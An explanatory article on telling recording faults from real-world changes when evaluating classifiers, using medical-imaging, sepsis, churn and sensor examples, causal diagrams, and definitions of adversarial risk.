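# Telling a Distorted Record from a Changed World When Evaluating Classifiers

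## One change in the data, two possible causes

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a computer program trained on examples, that sorts cases into categories. One program sorts mammograms by whether the woman should return for further tests. Another uses customers' listening histories to predict whether they are about to cancel their subscriptions. Classifiers work only from records, such as images, database rows or sensor readings, so there are two broad explanations when their outputs change. The same things may have been recorded differently, or the things themselves may have changed. An evaluator who has only the records and the outputs often cannot tell which happened, and the two call for different responses.

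### From the world to the answer

The target is the fact about the world that the classifier should report, such as whether a woman has cancer, and the ground truth is its actual value. The capture process produces the record that the classifier turns into an answer. This process includes the sensor, its settings, compression, transmission and the database operations that assemble a row. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats a medical image as an imperfect measurement of an anatomy that nobody observes directly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to business data, separating what a customer did from the activity figure that the company's software computes.

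The ground truth is also distinct from the label, which is the answer somebody has written next to a record in a dataset. A label comes from its own measurement. Castro and colleagues point out that when radiologists outline brain tumours by eye, a model trained on the outlines learns to reproduce how the radiologists draw, not the true extent of the tumour.

Suppose a dark shape appears in the picture from a car park camera. There may be a new object in the car park or dirt on the lens. Or suppose a clinic's scanner begins to show signs of infection in twice as many patients. There may be an outbreak, or the scanner may have lost its calibration.

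Hospitals meet the second puzzle often enough to have a name for the false version, a pseudo-outbreak, which Hasegawa, Sekar and colleagues (2025) define in *Pseudo-squared* as a rise in identified organisms without clinical evidence of infection. Flipse, Tromp and colleagues (2022) describe one from 2021 in *Pseudo-Outbreak of Bordetella parapertussis Caused by Contaminated Swabs in the Netherlands*. Tests at a Dutch teaching hospital found a relative of the whooping cough bacterium in a growing number of infants, and then in 16 of 22 healthcare workers. This was odd because the staff wore masks and the patients had private rooms. The laboratory's controls gave the expected results, and two other laboratories confirmed the finding in the original samples. But the swabs had come from the factory with the bacterium's DNA on them. When the hospital retested its 23 positive staff, 22 tested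 negative with swabs from a clean batch, and the other had been tested with a suspect swab again. Meanwhile, patients had been misdiagnosed and given antimicrobials.

Rechecking the record does not help with a fault of this kind. A sample from a contaminated device will test positive however often the laboratory repeats the analysis (*Healthcare-Associated Invasive Mould Diseases*, 2026).

Dirt on the lens and DNA on the swab are both record changes. A record change is a change in the capture process, or in the data after capture, but not in the world. A world change is a change in the things recorded, with the capture process unchanged. A world change that alters the ground truth, and so the right answer, is a target change, as when a patient falls ill. One that leaves the ground truth alone is an irrelevant world change. If dusk falls over the car park, or somebody repaints the wall, the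 camera accurately records a different scene, but the number of cars is the same. Irrelevance depends on the question. Nightfall does not matter to a program that counts cars, but it changes the right answer for one that switches on the lamps.

### Accuracy, predictive value and the test set

Accuracy is the share of a classifier's answers that are right. Developers estimate it on a test set, a collection of labelled cases that they keep out of training. The textbook chapter *The Accuracy of the Classifier*, from Inferential Thinking, suggests setting aside half the data before any training begins, because a classifier can do well on the cases it was trained on and badly on new ones. However, Castro and colleagues warn that developers who reuse a test set through many rounds of revision let information from it leak into the training, which makes the reported performance unrealistic.

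Accuracy is not very informative when the condition is rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study of 463,094 women, reports that radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. A program that never recalled anyone would be right about 99% of the time in such a population but would find no cancers. Evaluators therefore also need the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. In the German study, it was 17.9% for recalls with AI support and 14.9% without.

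Predictive value depends on how common the condition is, even when the test stays the same. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* (2020) gives the example of a test that catches 90% of the sick and correctly clears 80% of the healthy. A positive result is right 82% of the time if half the population is sick, but 19% of the time if 5% is sick.

All these figures describe the data they were measured on. A distribution shift is any difference, whatever its cause, between the data a classifier was tested on and the data it is later used on. The term covers acquisition shift, which comes from a change in how the data is captured, such as a new scanner, and prevalence shift, in which one class becomes more or less common.

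Once a classifier is in use, its accuracy is hard to measure because labels arrive late or not at all. A lender, for example, learns of a default months after granting the loan. In the meantime, evaluators often monitor the share of cases flagged. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently alongside human readers at 12 London sites. They monitored its recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy because nobody yet knew which women had cancer.

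### The same flagged share from two causes

We can conclude little from the flagged share, as a small example shows. Suppose a test flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and 20% of people are sick. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 180 of the 200 who are sick and 80 of the 800 who are healthy, for a total of 260, or 26%. The test is right about 180 of the sick and 720 of the healthy, so its accuracy is 90%.

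Some months later the test flags 50% of people. Perhaps the disease has spread and half the population is now sick. Or perhaps the disease is no more common than before, and a fault in the test has raised the false alarm rate among healthy people from 10% to 40%.

| Per 1,000 people | At the start | Sickness rises to 50% | False alarms rise to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Sick and flagged | 180 | 450 | 180 |
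| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 50 | 320 |
| All flagged | 260 | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| A positive result is right | 69% | 90% | 36% |

If the disease has spread, the test still works as well as it did, and a positive result is more likely to be correct than before. If the test is faulty, nearly two in three positive results are wrong. The test flags 50% of the people tested either way, so a clinic that has only the results cannot tell which has happened.

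These are not the only two possibilities. The flagged share is the share of people who are sick times the rate at which the test flags them, plus the share who are healthy times the false alarm rate. Because this is one equation with three unknowns, many combinations can produce the same flagged share. For example, if 40% of people are sick and the false alarm rate is about 23%, the test again flags 50%, with an accuracy of 82%. *Bayes Lines Tool (BLT)* (2022) presents a program that lists every combination that fits an observed count of positives, but users need outside knowledge to narrow the list.

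Epidemiologists often run the equation backwards to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the standard formula:

share sick = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. With the original 90% for each, a flagged share of 50% yields an estimate of (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 50% sick. This estimate is correct if the disease has spread. If the test is faulty, the estimate is wrong by 30 percentage points, and the error can't be detected from the calculation. The method is sound only "under constant test characteristics", as *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026) puts it, and here we don't know whether they have stayed constant.

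Good estimates of the test's error rates are also scarce. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The specificity came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people.

The full records contain more detail than the flagged share and sometimes reveal the cause of a change. But Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves that for some changes they cannot. A sensor reading is the sum of the true quantity, the sensor's bias and noise. A rise in the true quantity has the same effect on the readings as an equal rise in the bias, so no analysis of the readings alone can separate the two better than chance. Separating them requires outside information,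 such as the knowledge that a tank cannot fill faster than its pump allows.

Klymenko encountered this difficulty when running a diagnostic program on simulated sensors. Of the 207 slow sensor drifts the program detected, it attributed 2 to the sensor and 176 to a real change in the quantity being measured. When a second sensor measured how fast the quantity was changing, the program attributed 198 of 213 drifts to the sensor. With a single sensor, it correctly attributed faults that leave a mark in the data, such as a reading stuck at one value, at least 99% of the time. The record alone can therefore reveal an obvious fault, but not one that resembles a plausible change in the world.

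Two hospital cases roughly match the two columns of the table. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients setting off a sepsis alarm rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. They attributed the rise to a change in the patients, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the patients who remained were sicker. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) report that an AI system in a Scottish screening programme recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before a software update on the X-ray machines, and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The AI system had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed roughly the same, so a sudden rise in cancer is an unlikely explanation.

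The sepsis case is less tidy than the table. The middle column assumes that the test still flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A new illness with similar symptoms could raise the false alarm rate to 40%, just as a fault would, even if nothing were broken and the target disease were no more common. A fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that the record is faulty. COVID-19 may have been partly that kind of illness for a sepsis alarm, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we don't know how many of the extra alarms were right.

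Several causes can also act at once. In Kelly and colleagues' London trial, the AI system at first recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers point to newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become more sparing with recalls, and a different mix of cases.

### Three practical questions

Suppose a shadow appears on an image of a healthy lung. The answer "healthy" is still right if the shadow comes from dust on the detector, but it has become wrong if the shadow comes from a tumour. The two images could be identical, so an evaluator has to know what caused the shadow before marking any answer as an error.

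An evaluator who blurs photographs and keeps their old labels tests whether the classifier keeps its answer when it should. A program that gives every photograph the same answer would pass. To test whether a classifier responds to a real difference, the evaluator also needs cases in which the true label changes along with the image.

The cause of the change also determines what to repair. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service whose records show a drop in listening. If customers really are listening less, more of them will leave, and the model may need retraining or recalibration. If a failed database join has filled the activity column with zeros, the customers are as loyal as before and the join needs fixing. For real changes, *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, but only reweighting or recalibration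 when the mix of inputs has changed.

Assuming the wrong cause can give a worse performance estimate than ignoring the shift. Leest and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a churn model's current F1 score, a performance measure that runs from 0 to 1, without fresh labels. One method assumes that the population has changed, the other that the records have. When the population had changed, the population method was off by 0.01 on average and the records method by 0.41; an estimate that assumed unchanged performance was off by 0.12. When the join had failed, the population method was off by 0.16, the records method by 0.05, and the unchanged-performance estimate by 0.09.

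## Drawing the causal model: world, record and label

To avoid assuming the wrong cause, an evaluator has to list the possible causes. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a list of variables with an equation for each one that depends on others. A diagram of the model shows where a fault in the record or a change in the world would enter the data, and which labels each could alter.

### Variables, arrows and interventions

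The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. One variable is the position of the knob, from 0 for off to 3 for high. Others state whether the grill has a gas supply, whether somebody presses the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill (1 for yes, 0 for no). Three equations determine the rest:

- gas level = gas supply × knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
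- meat cooked = flame × meat on grill

If there is gas, the knob is at 3, somebody presses the igniter and there is meat on the grill, then the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Each equation describes a mechanism, with the effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal diagram. The diagram has less information than the equations because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level, but not how much.

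Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If somebody lights a low flame with kerosene, "flame = 1" replaces the model's equation for the flame, and the other two equations stay the same. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it. Researchers write this intervention as do(flame = 1). Merely seeing a low flame is different, because it would give us a reason to think that the knob was low. If we know that somebody lit the flame with kerosene, we learn nothing about the knob from it.

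This reasoning relies on modularity, which means that one mechanism can change while the others stay intact. Few real mechanisms are as exact as the grill's, so most models use probabilities instead of fixed equations. Castro and colleagues describe a radiologist who looks at a scan and decides whether to refer the patient for further tests. The probability of a referral given the scan, written P(referral ∣ scan), depends on the radiologist's judgement and on guidelines. New guidelines would change only this probability, while an ageing population would change only which scans arrive.

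A record change alters the mechanism that turns the world into data, while a world change alters a mechanism earlier in the causal chain. One event can do both. For example, buying a better scanner changes a hospital's images and may also attract sicker patients. In that case, the diagram needs one arrow from the purchase to the images and another from the purchase to the patients.

### Target, manipulation and other causes

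In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) used a causal model to define which alterations a classifier should withstand. In their diagram, three groups of causes together produce the record X: the target Y, the factors M that someone could manipulate in the setting at hand, and all other causes Z. If X is an image of a handwritten digit, Y is the digit, M might be a rotation or a sideways shift, and Z might be the writer's style.

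They define a valid perturbation as an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged, so the original answer is still correct. An intervention on Y is not valid because it changes the true answer. If somebody rewrites a 7 as a 3, a classifier that answers "3" is right. Interventions on Z are excluded only because nobody can carry them out. In a medical application, for example, Z might include the patient's genes.

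M covers both features of the world and changes to the record. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the lighting and location of an elephant in a photograph belong to the world, whereas rotating a stored image changes only the record. We can therefore use their model to establish that "elephant" is still the right answer, but not whether the camera should be checked for a fault.

The do() notation matters here because M and Y may be related in the training data. Perhaps photographers found most of their elephants in daylight. Somebody who deliberately darkens a photograph breaks that link, because the darkness no longer depends on which animal is in the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the three causes as independent:

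p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x ∣ y, z, m)

The last factor is the mechanism that produces the image. By modularity, it is the same for altered and unaltered images.

They built a classifier around this formula and named it deep CAMA, short for "causal manipulation augmented model". Most image classifiers learn a direct route from the image to the answer. Deep CAMA learns to generate an image from a digit, a style and a manipulation, and it classifies a new image by finding the digit that best explains it:

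1. The developers train the model on clean images with M fixed at zero, or do(m = 0). They can also add altered images, for which the model estimates M.
2. Given a new image, one network estimates M from the image alone. Another estimates Z from the image, the estimate of M and each candidate digit in turn.
3. The model calculates how probable the image would be for each digit. Bayes' rule converts the results into a probability for each answer.
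4. If the developers have a batch of altered images, they can fine-tune the model on them without labels. They adjust only the networks that deal with M, since moving a digit across the page does not change what a 7 looks like or how people write.

Zhang and colleagues tested Deep CAMA on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by shifting the digits vertically or horizontally. An ordinary network trained on clean digits failed on shifted ones. Adding digits shifted in one direction to its training data helped with that direction but could make it worse at the other. Deep CAMA trained only on clean digits was just slightly better than the ordinary network. It became clearly more robust after fine-tuning on unlabelled images with the same kind of shift, and 1% of the shifted test images was enough. Fine-tuning on vertical shifts did not change its performance on horizontal ones,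 so the benefit came from exposure to the particular shift.

In another check, they trained deep CAMA on shifted digits as well and had it redraw them with M set to zero. The digits kept their identity but moved back to the centre, so the model had separated position from content.

These results date from 2020 and come from small, simple images. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, deep CAMA classified 88.85% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.60% for a conventional network with twice as many channels. Zhang and colleagues used only two classes because similar generative classifiers scored below 50% on the full set of ten. Their definition of a valid perturbation is more useful to an evaluator than deep CAMA itself, and it applies to any model.

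### Putting the world between target and record

In Zhang and colleagues' diagram, an arrow runs directly from the target to the record. Castro and colleagues add the patient's unobserved anatomy and call it Z. (This Z is different from the "other causes" above.) Since the image X is a measurement of Z, the diagram includes the arrow Z → X. A new scanner changes P(X ∣ Z), the distribution of images for a given anatomy, but doesn't change the patients.

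Castro and colleagues use a selection diagram to compare two settings, such as a laboratory and a hospital. This is a causal diagram with an extra variable D that indicates which setting the data came from. An arrow from D to a variable means that the mechanism behind that variable may differ between the settings. Anyone who leaves out the arrow is assuming that the mechanism is the same in both.

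The position of Y depends on how the label came about. A disease shapes the anatomy, which shapes the image, so a label that reports the disease itself belongs at the start: Y → Z → X. Castro and colleagues call the task of predicting such a label anticausal, because the classifier reasons from effect to cause. If somebody produces the label by looking at the image, it belongs at the end: Z → X → Y. They call this task causal. The two chains correspond to two products of probabilities:

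- anticausal: P(Y) P(Z ∣ Y) P(X ∣ Z)
- causal: P(Z) P(X ∣ Z) P(Y ∣ X)

The products contain five different factors, since P(X ∣ Z) appears in both. Castro and colleagues name a type of shift for each:

| Shift | Factor that changes | Task | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | Causal | Different ages or diets | Often none; reweighting if the model is too simple |
| Annotation | P(Y ∣ X) | Causal | A new grading scale, less experienced annotators | Recalibrating labels or labelling again |
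| Prevalence | P(Y) | Anticausal | A disease becomes more common | Reweighting the classes |
| Manifestation | P(Z ∣ Y) | Anticausal | A disease affects the body differently | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | P(X ∣ Z) | Either | A new scanner or imaging protocol | Aligning and normalising images, or adapting the model |

Acquisition shift is a change in the record. Population, prevalence and manifestation shifts are normally changes in the world. Annotation shift is a change in the labels, which can happen while the patients and images stay exactly the same, so an evaluator who considers only the world and the record will misdiagnose it.

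Manifestation shift is a change in the world that can harm a classifier without changing anyone's correct label. If COVID-19 set off sepsis alarms in patients without sepsis, it did so by changing P(Z ∣ Y) for those patients.

Several factors can change together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, then used in hospitals with weaker scanners and older patients. The selection diagram has one arrow from D to the anatomy and another from D to the image. Castro and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data could learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

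Machine-learning researchers call these shifts covariate, concept, target, conditional and domain shift, roughly matching the five rows of the table in order. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) found in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that researchers still use several terms for the same concept and define "data drift" in conflicting ways, so it is safer to state which factor changed.

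Most of the machine-learning terms also describe changes in X and Y alone, with no variable for the world in between. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, illustrate the problem this can cause with an invented example. A sepsis model works well at the hospital that developed it but fails at another, where the input data looks different. Investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones, but it hardly helps. The second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right repair is to calibrate the measurements. A change in P(Y ∣ X) could also come from a change in the disease mechanism, a hidden common cause or the way patients entered the data, and each of these needs a different repair even though the statistics can be the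 same.

### Where the label comes from

Castro and colleagues suggest testing the arrow between image and label by asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. If so, the image is a cause of the label.

A photograph of a skin lesion can have one label that depends on the photograph and another that does not. A pathologist diagnoses melanoma from a tissue sample, so editing the photograph would not affect the diagnosis. The disease causes both the lesion's appearance and the biopsy result. But dermatologists also grade lesions as benign, suspicious or malignant by looking at the photograph, and editing it could change the grade.

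A radiologist who traces a tumour by hand on an MRI scan relies on the scan's contrast and resolution, so changing the scan's pixels could change the outline. Editing the outline would not change the scan.

A distorted record can change the label even when the world stays the same. Suppose a fault blurs a scan before anyone labels it. A biopsy would give the same result, but a radiologist may outline the tumour differently because its edge is no longer visible. An evaluator who treated the outline as the ground truth would wrongly conclude that the tumour had changed.

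If the blurring happens after the labelling, the stored outline stays the same. An evaluator who keeps it as the label for the blurred scan can defend it as the best available measurement of the tumour, but not as what a radiologist would have drawn on the blurred scan. A classifier could meet one of these standards and fail the other.

Some alterations require a new label even when nobody looks at the image again. If a developer mirrors a scan, they must also mirror the tumour's outline, or it will mark the wrong side, even though the patient's tumour has not moved. A label for the whole image, such as "melanoma", stays the same. Castro and colleagues likewise distinguish alterations that should leave a prediction unchanged from those that should change it to match.

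The direction of the arrow also affects training. Developers often have many images but few labels, and hope the unlabelled images will help. Castro and colleagues argue that in theory they cannot help with hand-drawn outlines, because more scans contain no information about how annotators draw. They may help with biopsy labels, where the disease influences how the images look. When Castro and colleagues wrote, they knew of no study that had systematically tested this prediction in medical imaging.

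The editing test doesn't always give a clear result. Some developers extract labels from radiology reports, which a radiologist may have written after seeing blood tests as well as the scan. The image is then only one of the label's causes. Similarly, an annotator who knows a tumour's grade may draw its edge differently. Castro and colleagues would add an arrow from the disease to the outline, but the outline would still depend on the image.

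They leave open how to treat an expert whose visual diagnoses nearly always match the biopsy. Treating such labels as biopsy results may be reasonable for training, but not for a study of distorted images. The expert's agreement with biopsies on clear images is no evidence about what the expert would say when the image is blurred, and the editing test still shows an arrow from image to label.

### True and recorded values in a data pipeline

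Leest and colleagues apply the same separation to rows in a database. They write X for the true features of a customer, such as how much music the customer played, and Y for the true outcome, such as whether the customer left. The database contains recorded versions of both, X\* and Y\*. Four mechanisms can change:

- P(X), which customers there are and what they do
- P(Y ∣ X), how behaviour relates to leaving
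- P(X\* ∣ X), how the software turns behaviour into recorded features
- P(Y\* ∣ Y), how the company records who left

The classifier receives only X\*. To see how the failed join affects these mechanisms, suppose the streaming service has 1,000 customers. Of the 800 who are active, 5% will leave, and of the 200 who are inactive, 50% will leave, for a total of 140 departures.

Suppose that the join fails for a random half of the customers, whose recorded activity drops to zero. The database then shows 600 inactive customers, the 200 who really are inactive and 400 who are not. Of the 600, 120 (100 + 20), or 20%, will leave. P(Y ∣ X) is the same as before, and the total number of departures is still 140. Only P(Y ∣ X\*) has changed, which makes "inactive" customers appear to an analyst to have become much more loyal.

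If 600 customers had really become inactive and the leaving rates had stayed the same, there would be 320 departures. The recorded activity would be the same in both cases.

The three sets of symbols are easy to confuse, because each group of researchers uses X for something slightly different:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Castro and colleagues | Leest and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Y | No separate symbol | Y |
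| State of the world behind the record | No separate symbol | Z | X |
| Record | X | X | X\* |
| Label | Y | Y | Y\* |
| A change in capture | Part of M | Changes P(X ∣ Z) | Changes P(X\* ∣ X) |

Leest and colleagues do not study changes in P(Y\* ∣ Y), on the grounds that these affect only how performance is measured and not the performance itself. That is reasonable for engineers who want to repair a pipeline. But evaluators have to measure performance, so their diagram needs Y\* too.

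### How to draw the diagram

Castro and colleagues recommend six steps for medical images. The procedure below adapts them to other kinds of records and separates the target from its label.

1. State the target as a fact about the world, and note what evidence would settle it.
2. Reconstruct the history of the dataset. Castro and colleagues suggest finding out who or what produced the labels and how reliably, which people the dataset covers, which devices and protocols produced the images, and how the developers split the data for training and testing.
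3. Draw the true quantities and the arrows between them as if every measurement were perfect. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* attributes this advice to the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins, and says that it lets researchers deal with other problems before measurement error.
4. Add a recorded version of each quantity that the dataset contains, with an arrow from the true value to the recorded one.
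5. Add the settings that govern the recording, such as the software version or the age of the data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, call these modulators and give them their own place in the diagram.
6. Apply the editing test to every label. If editing the record could have changed the label, draw an arrow from the record to the label.
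7. Add a variable for the setting, such as the hospital or the month, and draw an arrow from it to everything whose mechanism may differ.
8. Add a variable for whether a case enters the dataset, and draw an arrow to it from everything that influences this.
9. Go through the missing arrows. Each one is an assumption that there is no direct effect, so show the diagram to somebody who knows the clinic or the pipeline, and correct it.

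The diagram should include every variable that matters to the question, but no more detail than that. For the skin lesions, it might look like this:

- melanoma → lesion → photograph → visual grade → selection for biopsy
- lesion → biopsy result
- camera → photograph
- clinic → camera
- clinic → melanoma

The arrow from the clinic to melanoma means that the disease may be more common among one clinic's patients than another's. Less obviously, the diagram also shows that a change in the record can affect which lesions are biopsied. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera that makes harmless moles look darker. Dermatologists who grade the photographs then find more of them suspicious and refer more patients for biopsy. The biopsy results are as reliable as before, but a smaller share of the biopsied lesions is malignant. In a dataset of biopsied lesions, this record change would look like a fall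 in the prevalence of melanoma.

### Three hard cases

Lighting belongs in M for a program that recognises elephants, but it is part of Y for a program that switches on lamps at nightfall. The two diagrams have the same physical arrows and differ only in the choice of target, so the procedure begins with the target.

It can also be unclear whether lighting belongs to the world or to the capture process. Daylight over a car park is part of the scene. The lamp built into a dermatologist's camera is part of the instrument, although it too lights the subject. A floodlight that the car park's owner installed to help the camera could belong to either. If the program counts cars, this choice doesn't change the correct count. It does matter for the repair, so it makes sense to treat the floodlight as part of the capture process if the people who maintain the camera also maintain the floodlight.

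Sample selection is harder to place, because it can change a dataset while the world and the capture process both stay the same. Castro and colleagues use a variable S, which is 1 for cases that enter the dataset and 0 for those that do not. The consequences depend on which arrows lead into S:

- If only the image affects selection, then P(Y ∣ X) is the same in the dataset as in the population. A classifier can in principle still learn the right relation, although the mix of images is unrepresentative.
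- If only the target affects selection, as when a hospital admits mainly the sick, the result resembles a prevalence shift.
- If both affect selection, the dataset can contain a relation between image and target that does not exist in the population.

The last of these is easy to reproduce. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer and that half of all scans are blurred, whether or not the patient is ill. A research archive keeps every scan from patients with cancer, but only the sharp ones from healthy patients. The archive then has 100 blurred scans, all from patients with cancer. A classifier trained on it could learn to predict cancer whenever a scan is blurred, although in the clinic only 20% of patients with blurred scans have cancer. This relation comes entirely from the archive's rule, without any record change or world change, and testing the classifier on other scans from the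 archive will not reveal the problem.

Labels are measurements and can be wrong. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* classifies measurement errors by whether errors in different variables share a cause, and by whether an error in one variable affects the measurement of another. An evaluator mainly needs to know whether errors in the label and the record can occur together.

Random errors in the labels make a good classifier look worse, but errors that the labels share with the record can completely hide a classifier's mistakes. If a clerk mistypes 3% of the labels at random, a perfect classifier appears to be only 97% accurate. Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and that 30 of the tumours are invisible because the scans are blurred. The radiologist labels those 30 patients healthy, and so does the classifier. If the classifier also agrees with the radiologist about everyone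 else, it appears to be 100% accurate even though it has missed 30% of the tumours.

More labels of the same kind would not expose the shared error. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* notes that correcting for measurement error usually requires information from outside the original data, such as a subsample with error-free measurements of the key variables. Biopsies or later scans could provide that information here.

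The relation between Y and Y\* can also change over time. Butler and colleagues point out that when doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 definition with Sepsis-3, the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so the same patient could be labelled differently. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international classification until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. In cancer care, more sensitive diagnostic tools can move patients from one recorded stage to another without their health changing. In a diagram without a separate Y\*, all three would look like changes in the patients.

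### The diagram is an assumption

None of these methods learns its diagram from data. Zhang and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the causal relationships, and Castro and colleagues concede that identifying the assumptions is the real challenge. Data often cannot determine the diagram. A table of scans and referrals shows that the two are related, but it is hard to tell from the table alone whether scans cause referrals or the reverse. If the diagram is wrong, the conclusions may be wrong too, and the data may not reveal the error. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, meet the same difficulty with programs that learn by acting in an environment. They separate changes in what the program observes from changes in how the environment behaves. In their experiments they know which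 component changed because they changed it themselves, and they leave inferring an unknown source from data to future research.

But evaluators who draw no diagram make the same kind of assumption without stating it. For example, someone who blurs a photograph and keeps the old label assumes that the blur does not affect the right answer, and someone who reweights old data to match new data assumes that the capture process has not changed. Putting these assumptions in a diagram lets a radiologist or a data engineer see them and object.

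We can also test some arrows. A developer can show annotators an edited image and see whether they label it differently. A hospital can scan the same test object on two machines, and if the images differ, there should be an arrow from the machine to the image. A diagram also implies that some variables are unrelated once we know the values of others, and the data may contradict this.

A causal model can still help when its diagram contains small mistakes. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial tables of data from a causal model and gave deep CAMA a partly wrong diagram. In one test, the diagram mislabeled some effects of the target as separate causes of the other effects. Accuracy fell, but deep CAMA remained more robust than an ordinary network as long as the errors were not too severe. In a harsher test, they swapped variables between these two roles. Swapping one pair did little harm,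 but robustness became much worse as they swapped more. This evidence is limited, since each experiment used only 1,000 artificial cases and the researchers knew the true diagram.

The reply therefore justifies drawing a diagram, but not trusting it. Some arrows will remain uncertain however carefully people examine the records. With Klymenko's single sensor, for example, a slow drift looks the same as a real change. The system maps of Leest and colleagues allow for this by including "cannot determine" as a possible result when known outside causes do not explain a shift and a hidden fault is still possible. An evaluator who reaches that result needs a new measurement.

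## Deciding the right answer for an altered input

To score a classifier on an altered input, an evaluator needs to know the correct answer. The original label can serve as that answer, but it may be out of date if the alteration reflects a real change. This problem also arises in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that researchers in this field were using three definitions of failure.

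### Three definitions of failure

Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. The classifier's answer to x is h(x), and the true label is c(x). Somebody may change x into any x′ within a distance r, where distance could be the number of altered entries in a database row. The definitions differ in what the evaluator compares the new answer with:

- prediction change: the classifier fails if h(x′) ≠ h(x)
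- corrupted instance: the classifier fails if h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error region: the classifier fails if h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

In each case, the risk is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed alteration causes a failure:

risk = Pr[some x′ within distance r of x causes a failure]

This is a worst-case measure, since one harmful alteration is enough however many harmless ones there are.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, the alteration changes only the record. If there are 12 cars in a car park and dirt on the lens hides one, the right count is still 12, which is c(x). Under the error-region definition, the alteration changes the world. If one of the 12 cars has driven away, the new picture is accurate and the right count is 11, which is c(x′). The prediction-change definition compares the classifier's predictions on x and x′ without using the right count for either.

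However, the function c takes only a record as input, so its output is the same whatever caused the alteration. We can read c(x′) as the right answer for a case that x′ records accurately. For the lung image with a tumour-like shadow, c(x′) is "tumour" even if the shadow is only dust, so the evaluator has to know the cause before choosing a definition. If a car leaves and the lens also gets dirty, c(x) and c(x′) may both be wrong, and the evaluator should use the number of cars present when the camera took the picture.

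The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if no allowed alteration changes the correct answer, so that c(x′) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption truth proximity. If the classifier was also right about every original input, the prediction-change definition gives the same result. Diochnos and colleagues consider both assumptions natural for some image tests, in which people can't tell the altered picture from the original.

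Test designers often try to choose alterations that satisfy truth proximity. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested image models with electronic noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, but left out zoom blur and motion blur because these may change a picture's meaning. Whether they do depends on the target. A parked car with streaks behind it is still a car, but the streaks can make it look as if it is moving. If someone added the streaks to a stored photograph, the true answer is still "parked", but the photograph is now misleading.

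### A perfect classifier with 50% error

An example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose each input is a number x, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and its true label is positive if x is at least 0. The classifier follows exactly this rule, so it is perfect. An alteration may change x by up to 0.5.

Suppose 0.3 moves to −0.1, and the classifier answers "negative". Under the error-region definition, this answer is correct because −0.1 is negative. The same reasoning applies to every other input, so the worst-case error is 0%. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the answer is wrong because the original number was positive. Any input between −0.5 and 0.5 can cross zero, which is half of all inputs, so the worst-case error is 50%. The prediction-change definition also gives 50%, because the classifier changes its answer for the same inputs.

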